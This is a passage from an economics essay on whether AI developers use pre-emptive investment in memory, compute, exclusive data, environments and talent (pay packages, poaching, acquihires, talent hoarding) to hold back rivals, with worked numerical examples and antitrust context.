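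Memory comes closer to a test of the theory, because one developer, OpenAI, went directly to the manufacturers and named a quantity. In October 2025 it signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for production of 900,000 memory wafers a month, a large fraction of the industry's output at the time. Memory prices were already rising and soon rose much faster. In January 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise 55–60% in a single quarter.

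The memory shortage mostly affected buyers outside AI. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. Phone and personal computer makers faced higher prices for the same chips. Booking memory in advance would have been a poor way for OpenAI to weaken Anthropic or Google, since Nvidia, Broadcom and Google all buy memory in huge quantities and can outbid laptop makers.

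There is also no sign that OpenAI protected itself from the price increase, as the theory requires. The agreements were letters of intent with no public price. Unless OpenAI had also fixed the price it would pay, it would have been in the position of the firm whose profit fell to $450. The agreements are better evidence that OpenAI feared a shortage, though announcing such large agreements may have brought the shortage forward by prompting others to stock up.

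Figures on power are the scarcest. A data centre that holds a place in the queue for a grid connection delays whoever comes next, even if it never uses the electricity. In that respect, holding a site with power shuts out rivals more effectively than holding chips, because rivals can't get a substitute from another supplier. But the same site can serve any tenant, and its owner is often a landlord or utility with no stake in which developer wins. On-site generators, such as those Anthropic reportedly ordered, also reduce the advantage of securing a grid connection first, at least until generator makers run out of production slots.

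Anthropic has also limited how much rivals can raise its costs by buying up chips. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and uses its own software to move work between them. If a rival bought up one kind, Anthropic's costs would rise only by the difference between using that chip and the next best. This flexibility is expensive to develop, and most smaller companies depend on a single design.

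### Renting to competitors

SpaceX's own AI division competes with Anthropic, yet from December 2026 SpaceX will rent Anthropic about $3.1 billion of computing a month. This is evidence against the idea that developers are trying to deprive each other of compute. The rent comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, which is more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter and well above the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter.

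Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply computing to Anthropic while selling rival models, and a rough calculation shows when that makes sense. Suppose Google makes a profit of 30 cents on each dollar of computing it rents out, which means the computing costs it 70 cents. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $2 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. If Google kept the chips and served the customers Anthropic had to turn away, it could therefore earn up to $2 of revenue from the same computing. If half of those customers chose Gemini, Google would make 30 cents of profit, the same as from renting, so keeping the chips would be more profitable only if more than half did.

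Google could hardly count on winning half of Anthropic's customers, because OpenAI and others would compete for them too. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, which would lose value if it withheld chips. SpaceX has a weaker case for withholding, because fewer of Anthropic's customers would move to xAI's Grok. Renting out the chips is currently more profitable for both companies than withholding them. Competition between suppliers widens the difference, because a developer that one supplier turned away could go to another.

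That could change if a supplier's own model improved. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it could suffer if they cut off its compute, raised the price or ended the contracts. Its long agreements protect it from most of this until the 2030s, but the SpaceX deal does not. Once that deal's initial periods end in January and March 2027, SpaceX can take the capacity back on 90 days' notice, while Anthropic normally books replacements more than a year ahead. PitchBook's $3–5 billion estimate for an emergency move was for a contract less than half the size.

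The rental is good evidence that SpaceX was not trying to cut Anthropic off from compute in 2026, but weak evidence about 2027. Whether SpaceX would use the exit clause against a competitor depends on how much it needs the rent. A tenant paying $37 billion a year would be very hard to replace at short notice. If SpaceX ended the rental, it would have to find other uses for hundreds of thousands of chips while Anthropic bid up the price of everyone else's. The clause may be more useful to SpaceX for negotiating the rent than for cutting off a competitor.

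## Data: exclusive licences, suppliers and user records

Any number of developers can use the same newspaper archive at once, unlike an hour of a chip's time. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that society can gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, but that a firm may hoard its data for fear that a competitor with access to it would displace the firm.

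A developer that wants to use data to hold back a rival needs an exclusive licence, control of a supplier, training material made only for it, or records of its own users.

### Licences from publishers and platforms

Suppose two developers each earn $100 million a year. If both license a publisher's archive, each earns $110 million before licence fees. If only one does, it earns $125 million and the other earns $90 million. Each would pay up to $20 million to avoid being the only one without the archive, so the publisher can collect $40 million by selling to both. An exclusive licence would bring in at most $35 million, the difference between the two developers' profits when only one has the archive. Exclusivity earns the publisher more only if it gives the developers a higher combined profit than licensing to both, as it would if the sole holder earned $135 million.

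Publishers have mostly sold licences to several buyers. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024 worth over $250 million. It later signed a deal worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta train on its archives, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. Together the two buyers pay up to about $100 million a year, far less than the roughly $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX in rent from December 2026.

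The Associated Press licensed its news to Google in January 2025 (Digiday, *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*). In November 2026 it became the first news publisher that Anthropic paid (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Condé Nast, which has licensed content to OpenAI since 2024, added a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Reddit said in February 2024 that it had made $203 million from licensing, and press reports cited in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) valued its deal with Google at $60 million. Reddit signed with OpenAI in May 2024.

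A data seller's first customers will pay less if it cannot promise to stop selling the same data, an effect that *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) discusses as "data dilution". Without that promise, the first developer to license an archive has a head start only until another one does.

Many recent licences do not cover training. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, found that training was becoming less common in them (The Media Copilot, 2026, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*). OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the *Washington Post*, for example, lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotes and links. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first buyer of a collective licence that pays publishers according to how AI products use their work (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).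 Such a scheme earns more with every buyer, so its members have little reason to offer exclusivity.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an estimate that training text has a half-life of about seven years, so it would lose less than a fifth of its value in two years. An exclusive archive could therefore give a developer a lasting advantage. But Anthropic had built one of the strongest models before it paid any news publisher, so licensed news cannot have mattered much to which developer was ahead.

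### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that organises people to label and write training data for model developers. Meta received a 49% non-voting stake, according to Nguyen (2025) in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*. It also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, who kept his seat on Scale's board.

Scale's other customers competed with Meta and worried that it would learn what they were working on. Anyone who sees an order for 5,000 graded tax returns, for example, can tell what the next model is supposed to do well. According to The Star's *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google accounted for about $150 million of Scale's $870 million in revenue in 2024, and within days of the deal it was planning to leave. Microsoft and xAI were also backing away.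 Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had begun to pull back months before, was phasing out its remaining work with Scale.

A month after the investment, Scale cut 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that Scale appointed a chief executive from Google Cloud in July 2026 and expected its business applications to overtake its data business within 18 months. Scale cut dozens more jobs that year from the team that serves AI labs, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*.

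The customers that left had plenty of alternatives. Scale's competitor Surge had already reported $1.2 billion in revenue for 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Mercor, which supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reported that Mercor raised the money in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

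A data company can expand much faster than a chip factory, by recruiting more people. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, who can work for anyone. So if Meta hoped to deprive its rivals of data, they could quickly replace what they lost, and Meta's own stake lost value when they took their business elsewhere. The stake also did not meet all of Meta's needs, since by June 2026 Meta had drafted some of its own engineers to label data, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026).

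### Expert-written tasks and simulated workplaces

Much of the newer spending goes on material for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. Each task needs an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a software project with a known bug.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a close replica of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Two suppliers independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. At $1,000 a task, a developer would pay $10 million for 10,000 tasks, or $40–50 million to keep them from its rivals. The supplier would earn about as much from the exclusive deal as from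 selling the tasks to four or five developers.

Total spending on reinforcement-learning environments is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The venture capital firm Wing estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even the larger figure is small beside the $19 billion or so that OpenAI expected to spend on research computing in 2026.

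Tasks also lose value as models improve. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may discard the task and move on to harder ones, so buying tasks early gives only a brief lead. Suppliers know this and have a reason to sell each product widely before its value drops. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that Chinese labs have bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they knew those products worked. The first buyer pays to discover which environments have bugs or reward the wrong behaviour, and later buyers avoid that cost. Exclusive licences only partly prevent later buyers from benefiting, because a supplier that has built one PowerPoint replica makes fewer mistakes on the next.

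Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The estimate covers data work in general, and nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

Some developers avoid the problem by building environments themselves. One supplier told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. A lab that does so avoids paying the supplier's margin, keeps its training priorities secret and doesn't need an exclusivity clause.

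### Records of a developer's own users

A developer can collect one kind of data by having customers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each sale produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product wins more sales. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks.

Rivals can sometimes buy similar records from someone else. Developers in China have offered 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a user worked, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete workplace task, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The founder of one profitable app company asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on technology, and the friend said to sell the company's data instead. Contracts also limit the supply. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, forbid it to train on what the schools enter.

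The evidence on whether more records give a lasting lead is mixed and comes mostly from older products. In research that Jones and Tonetti cite, Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data, so a rival with a quarter of the history would get half the improvement. Another study found little evidence that search engines became less accurate when they kept user logs for less time. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2023 study of search data in which each extra observation was worth more to a firm that already held many.

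AI developers' record gives little support to the idea that a lead reinforces itself. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude for years, yet OpenAI has not kept a steady lead in model quality. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and that open models trailed closed ones by only about four months. User records may help a developer build its next model, but the developer has to build a new one several times a year.

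### What weakens exclusivity

As models improve, they can produce some of the data that developers used to buy. ChinaTalk expects that a developer will eventually ask a model such as GPT-6 Astra to write practice slides, or even build the environment for making them, instead of paying a supplier. Synthetic data makes an exclusive contract less valuable because a rival needs only a good substitute for the licensed data. It could also help sellers. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* proposes a way to produce synthetic data that only chosen recipients can use.

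Copyright law determines whether a publisher can offer exclusive training rights. Authors sued Anthropic, and in June 2025 a US judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. Fair use requires no permission from the copyright holder. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that a court approved in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. The settlement does not let Anthropic stop other developers from using the same books, but a start-up would struggle to pay a similar amount.

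Anthropic told investors that courts had not authoritatively resolved how copyright applies to training, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). If higher courts agree with the 2025 ruling, a rival could buy an ordinary copy of a book and train on it even if another developer held an exclusive licence. If they require permission, exclusive licences would become much more powerful. Platforms may also be able to rely on contracts to restrict the use of their data. In September 2026 a court narrowed Reddit's lawsuit over Anthropic's use of its data, but let the claims for breach of contract and unfair competition continue.

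Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, weakens every kind of exclusivity. A developer that cannot buy a rival's PowerPoint environment can have the rival's model generate a few thousand good presentations and train on those. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation is common and not illegal in itself. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November.

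Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. ChinaTalk argues that distillation provides the easier first half of the improvement and that reinforcement learning has to provide the rest. If so, exclusive environments still give their owner an advantage, but a smaller one.

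### Would a rival back off?

How a rival responds to a tough or soft investment in data depends partly on whether it can see the investment and get something similar.

| Investment | Tough or soft | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive licence | Neither, once the rival has one | Buy the same licence |
| Stake in a data supplier | Tough only if the supplier is hard to replace | Change supplier |
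| Non-exclusive environments | Slightly soft, since the first buyer finds the faults | Buy the ones that worked |
| Exclusive environments | Tough | None until the new model appears |
| Records of own users | Tough | Fight for users, or retreat if capacity is short |

In the contest for a $100 million contract, if exclusive data makes each of firm 1's training runs count double, the effect on the odds is the same as halving the cost of its runs. Firm 2 again cuts its order from 25 runs to 22.2. If firm 2 recovers half the benefit through distillation, so that its own runs count one and a half times, it orders 24.5 runs, almost as many as before, though it is still worse off.

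Firm 2 will make even this small retreat only if it learns about the data in time. Developers often want exclusivity partly to keep their training plans secret, and a hidden purchase can improve a model without deterring rivals from building competing models.

User records are easier to notice, because rivals can roughly judge how many customers a developer has. If what firm 1 learns from each sale is worth $15 to it, it competes as if its unit cost were $15 lower. In the earlier market where firms set prices, firm 2 then cuts its price from $50 to $48, so competition becomes more intense. Where firms choose quantities, firm 2 cuts its output from 20 units to 15. AI developers are closer to choosing quantities while computing is short, but firm 1 also needs spare chips to serve the extra customers.

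## Talent: pay packages, poaching and buying companies for their staff

When a researcher leaves, a developer loses some of the knowledge of how to use its data and chips. Researchers call this knowledge a "recipe". It covers how large to make a model, how to mix the data and how to order the training steps, and a team works it out through many failed attempts. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that one full experiment on a large model can cost 100 million yuan (about $15 million) or more. A new hire who already knows which choices fail can therefore save an employer more than the hire's annual salary. Few people have this experience, because few companies own enough chips to provide it. A headhunter told the outlet that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the first main stage of building a model.

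A training recipe is nonrival, like a text archive, so when a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta learns the recipes the researcher knows and OpenAI can still use them. OpenAI loses the researcher's future work and part of its lead. Hiring from competitors therefore helps a developer that is behind more than one that is ahead. Meta, whose models trailed OpenAI's, was the most aggressive bidder of 2025.

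A leading developer has its own reason to pay a researcher more than their work brings in. Say the work brings in $20 million a year, and losing the researcher to a rival would cost the employer another $15 million in lost customers. The employer should then pay up to $35 million to keep them. Huxiu argues that the highest pay packages are set this way, with employers bidding according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. An outsider who sees a $35 million contract can't tell whether the researcher's work brings in $35 million or $20 million. Unlike spending on an unneeded data centre, the extra $15 million isn't wasted, because it only passes from shareholders to the researcher.

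### How employers try to keep researchers

Spending on researchers is a weaker commitment than spending on a data centre, because a researcher can resign. Employers therefore pay much of a package in shares that vest, meaning the employee earns them in instalments by staying. Someone with $40 million of shares vesting evenly over four years forfeits $30 million by leaving after the first year, and a rival that hires them usually has to cover the loss. Retention grants add new unvested shares as the old ones vest.

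These devices make a researcher expensive to poach, but they don't commit the employer to much. If the researcher leaves, the employer never hands over the $30 million, whereas Anthropic must pay Google for the computing it reserved even if it stops using it. The researcher's incentive to stay also depends on the share price. Leaving would cost the researcher $90 million if the shares tripled and $15 million if they halved.

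Notice periods and non-compete clauses delay a researcher's move rather than make it more expensive. Google DeepMind has used non-competes of six to twelve months on full pay, according to Clubic's *Cette startup éminente a dit non au rachat de Meta*. If open models trail closed ones by only about four months, a training recipe is mostly out of date by the time the researcher can use it elsewhere. DeepMind is based in London, where it can enforce such clauses if a court finds them reasonable. Courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, refuse to enforce them against employees. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

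In 2025 OpenAI complained that some offers to its researchers expired within hours or restricted whom the researchers could tell, according to The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*. A deadline that short resembles Schelling's binding final offer, because the researcher must answer before the current employer can improve its terms.

### Offers, pay and departures

In the summer of 2025 Meta set up a superintelligence lab under Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, and hired eight OpenAI researchers within two weeks. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the hiring to a burglary in an internal memo, according to IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026). The best-known figure from that summer, a $100 million signing bonus, is disputed. OpenAI's Sam Altman said publicly that Meta was making such offers, and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann agreed. Meta's spokesman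 Andy Stone denied that anyone had received one and said the number combined several kinds of pay.

| Who | Reported amount | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits to Meta's lab, 2025 | Signing bonuses of up to $100 million | Competitors' executives; Meta denied that anyone received one |
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple to Meta | Hundreds of millions of dollars over several years | Bloomberg report |
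| Andrew Tulloch, from Thinking Machines Lab to Meta | About $1.5 billion over six years | Press estimate |
| Noam Shazeer, from Character.AI to Google | $750 million to $1 billion | Estimate from a stake in Character.AI |
| Average OpenAI employee, 2025 | $1.5 million in shares | Financial documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal* |

Only the figure in the last row comes from company accounts, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. Across about 4,000 employees, that figure adds up to roughly $6 billion, about a third of what OpenAI expected to spend on research computing in 2026. Apple declined to match Meta's offer to Pang, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, perhaps because the package exceeded what Apple paid any of its leaders except the chief executive.

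Meta has struggled to keep the people it hires. Huxiu cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more favourable figure from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki found that three people joined Meta for each one who left in 2025, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. The two counts cover different jobs and probably different months, but both put Anthropic far ahead.

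Fast growth makes Anthropic's ratio look better, because a company that more than doubles its staff will have many arrivals for each exit. It also explains why the median tenure among Anthropic's researchers is only 0.8 years in Huxiu's article. If a team grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its members must have joined within that year, so the median would be under a year even if nobody left.

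Retention rates avoid this problem. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta, based on figures from the venture firm SignalFire. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* reported two-year retention rates of 63% to 80% at AI start-ups, with Anthropic's the highest.

Money alone does not explain the pattern, since Meta made the largest reported offers. Researchers also want computing power and a say in what they build, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). DeepMind had about 12 arrivals for each departure in 2023 but only two in 2026, while it was tightening its rules on publishing research. Anthropic offered a mission, but also shares that were rising fast in value before its November 2026 listing. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei worried about recruits who came for the money. Anthropic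 will find out how many employees stayed because of the share price once they can sell their vested shares.

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, is the clearest test of whether poaching can cripple a rival. Murati turned down a bid of about $1 billion from Meta, Clubic reported, and Meta then hired the founders one by one. By April 2026 it had taken at least seven members of the founding team, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). OpenAI took others. The start-up still had about 130 employees and kept recruiting well-known engineers. Meta's bid suggests that it wanted the team for its own use, though a buyer trying to remove a competitor might have bid too.

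### Paying for a team without buying the company

An acquihire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. In the newer form, which lawyers call a reverse acquihire, the buyer licenses a start-up's technology, hires its leaders and leaves the company in place. Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024, when it paid about $650 million to license Inflection AI's models and hired most of the start-up's employees, as 이 described in *회사 안 사고 핵심팀만 쏙… 빅테크서 확산하는 ‘인재 인수’*.

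Google's deal with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025 split the start-up in two. OpenAI had been negotiating to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Right after the talks failed, Google hired the chief executive, a co-founder and the core researchers, and paid about $2.4 billion for them and a licence. Three days later another coding start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including its products and customers.

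Nvidia made the largest deal of this kind in December 2025, with the chip designer Groq. Press reports put it at either $17 billion or $20 billion. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* explains the difference, reporting that $17 billion went to Groq and $3 billion to the employees who moved. Some of the other sums are less certain. *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* (Shibu, 2025) relies on a CNBC report, and the Decart figure in Under30CEO's *Acquihire Deals Go Big as Amazon Buys Decart's Tech and Team* comes from one unnamed source cited by Bloomberg.

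| Deal | Reported sum | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Inflection turned to business software |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not stated | Four of the five co-founders who moved left within two years |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026 |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Cognition bought the rest |
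| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Over $900 million | Chief executive joined Nvidia |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Groq sought $650 million to rebuild |
| Nvidia and Poolside, 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Founders stayed; 109 employees got job offers |
| Amazon and Decart, November 2026 | $7.5 billion | Founders and researchers to join Amazon |

The deal kept Shazeer at Google and away from OpenAI for less than two years, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026). In that time he helped lead Gemini, which caught up with its competitors, so Google may still think the price was fair.

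### Hiring to deny

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, modelled a company that buys a start-up partly to keep its staff from a competitor. They call the result talent hoarding, which means employing people who would be more productive elsewhere. Two firms compete in one market and the start-up operates in another, so the buyer's motive cannot be to remove a future competitor. Firm 1 discovers the start-up first. It knows how well the team would fit its own business but not firm 2's.

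Their example uses the same kind of market as the earlier factory example. Each firm has a unit cost of $40 and earns $400. A team that fits well cuts its new employer's unit cost by $15, raising the employer's profit to $900 and lowering its rival's to $225. A team that fits badly cuts it by only $3, raising the employer's profit to $484. The start-up earns $120 on its own, so firm 1 must pay at least that much for it.

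If the team fits firm 1 badly, buying the start-up brings in $84 and costs $120, a loss of $36. But if firm 1 passes and the team suits firm 2, firm 1's profit falls by $175. So firm 1 should buy the start-up whenever it thinks the chance that the team suits firm 2 is above 36/175, or about 21%.

A firm can sell or rent its chips to whoever would use them best, but it cannot sell people. In the example, moving the team from firm 1 to a well-matched firm 2 would raise the two firms' combined profit by $280, and that gain is lost. Firm 1 can still license the start-up's technology to firm 2, and that income makes hoarding more attractive. If technology accounts for half of the start-up's value, firm 1 should buy at a chance of only 15%.

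A company that hoards staff gains even if its rival never hears about it, so hoarding is closer to foreclosure than to a commitment meant to scare the rival off. Giacinta Cestone makes the link to foreclosure in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power Discussion*, which treats skilled staff as an essential input that a company may lock up to keep others from entering or expanding.

The motive to hoard weakens when the start-up is well known. If both firms can bid at once, the better-matched one normally wins in this kind of market. Hoarding also becomes unprofitable if the founders can bargain for more than about 37% of the gains from a sale. Character.AI and Windsurf were famous, had strong bargaining positions and could talk to several buyers, so the theory fits them less well than it fits small deals that attract little notice. Benkert and colleagues note that about 65% of the unreported acquisitions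 that five large technology companies made between 2010 and 2019 cost less than $25 million.

*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) describes a different motive. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $8 million to a start-up and $10 million to a large company, and the engineer would give up $3 million in pay to work at the start-up. To hire the engineer directly, the large company would have to pay $11 million, which is more than the work is worth to it. If it buys the start-up instead, nobody is left to bid against it. It can then pay the engineer the lowest salary they would accept, say $1 million, and pay the investors $7 million, which leaves it with a $2 million profit. The engineer would have been much better off without the deal.

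This describes AI's star researchers badly, because several other companies would bid for them, but it may fit their colleagues better. In October 2026 two former Groq engineers sued in Delaware, alleging that insiders received early payouts while Groq cancelled ordinary employees' options. The two models also disagree about the effect of competition. In Bar-Isaac and colleagues' model, extra buyers reduce the motive to hoard. In Benkert and colleagues' model, a third firm can make hoarding more common, although the motive disappears as the number of firms grows large.

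Acquired staff leave sooner than similar people whom the buyer hires directly. In a study by Ng and Stuart, cited by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, they stayed for 1.75 years, against 3.1 years for the direct hires. Amazon's experience with Adept, which GeekWire documented from LinkedIn profiles, fits this pattern. Short stays especially weaken the case for hoarding. If the team leaves firm 1 halfway through and joins firm 2, firm 1 avoids only half the $175 loss, so the minimum chance at which buying pays rises from 21% to at least 41%.

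### When ideas move with people

When staff change jobs, they also spread methods between companies, so no company keeps one to itself for long. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who led multimodal pre-training at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in 2024 and helping lay the basis for its Seedance video model. Adept's former chief executive, David Luan, claimed on leaving Amazon that Adept's technology and people were behind computer-use work at every major lab. Some methods spread even faster because candidates describe their team's work in job interviews.

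This leakage shrinks the reward for poaching. If a recipe brings in $10 million a month while only one developer has it, it is worth $240 million when the secret lasts two years and $60 million when it lasts six months. Leakage also gives developers a reason to keep results secret, but when DeepMind restricted publication, some of its researchers lost interest in staying. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, over claims that OpenAI drew confidential information out of job candidates.

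### What competition authorities have done

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority ruled that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, because most of Inflection's staff had moved to Microsoft along with their know-how and a licence. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had put little competitive pressure on others.

US law requires companies to report most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million before completing them, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*, but a non-exclusive licence combined with hiring may not count as an acquisition. The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would examine such deals, and one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, warned that firms may acquire talent "to preempt rivals". The Justice Department is investigating Google's agreement with Character.AI and has sent Nvidia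 a formal request for information about Groq. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the Groq deal, and that European merger rules may have a similar gap.

The legal dispute is over whether a team counts as an asset. The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, forbids buying assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. David Wong argues in *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, published in the National Law Review, that a start-up's leaders and core engineers should count as assets. Courts have not settled the question.

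Even with a clear rule, authorities would struggle to judge acquihires because they can't observe how well a team fits its buyer. In the example, suppose the start-up's customers gain $100 beyond what they pay, and lose it when the start-up closes. A ban on acquihires would then help customers on average only if the chance of a good fit is between about 21% and 35%. Below that range, badly matched firms don't buy, and above it, most deals lower the prices of the surviving products enough to make up for the loss. Benkert and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether stricter review is justified.

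### What AI-written code does to the value of staff

Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Mint reported from the prospectus that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of an engineer's worth. Revenue per employee, which also depends on much else, rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Anthropic kept hiring, and its research staff grew by about 150% over the year, according to Huxiu's figures.

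AI-written code lowers the return on hoarding many engineers and, for now, raises the price of the few people who decide which experiments to run. A lab might have enough chips for 20 experiments a month and ten engineers to write the code. If AI lets two engineers do that work, a rival that hires the other eight does not slow the lab down. But if the researcher who picks the experiments succeeds 30% of the time and a replacement would succeed 20% of the time, keeping that researcher gives the lab two extra successes a month. The gain rises to six if faster coding and more chips let the lab run 60 experiments.

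Those few researchers may not keep their premium. Axios reports that some want to cash in now because they expect AI systems to take over more of the work of improving models. OpenAI has reportedly hired Lilian Weng, another of Thinking Machines' co-founders, to work on that. If the work succeeds, companies will also have less reason to hoard researchers. In the acquihire example, if AI could give firm 2 most of the savings the team would bring, so that losing the team to firm 2 cost firm 1 only $30 instead of $175, it would never make sense for firm 1 to pay $36 to prevent the loss.

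AI engineers need chips to run, however. A lab that is turning customers away for lack of computing power has little to spare for them, so losing human engineers still hurts it, while a lab that ordered chips early can replace many of those it loses.

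## Tests of pre-emptive investment in older industries

In older industries, as in AI, it is hard to tell why a firm invested early. A firm that expands before a rival arrives may just be expecting more customers. If no rival ever appears, the expansion may have deterred entry, or perhaps nobody wanted to enter. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) note in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* that researchers who cannot see a firm's costs or profits cannot easily estimate what it would have done if it had ignored potential rivals.

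### Separating deterrence from growth

Researchers get round the problem by comparing cases in which entry was very unlikely, uncertain or certain. Only uncertain entry gives a firm a reason to spend money on deterrence. Ellison and Ellison (2011) built a test on this idea using market size. In the earlier factory example, the established firm would build 30 units of capacity if nobody else could enter, but it built 35.5 to keep out a newcomer with an entry cost of $150. Suppose the number of customers changes and everything else stays the same.

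| Customers, compared with the original market | Can firm 1 keep the newcomer out? | Capacity firm 1 builds | Capacity relative to market size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | It has no need to, because the newcomer would lose money anyway | 15 | 30 |
| The same | Yes | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| One and a half times | Yes, but only just | 60 | 40 |
| Twice as many | No | 60 | 30 |

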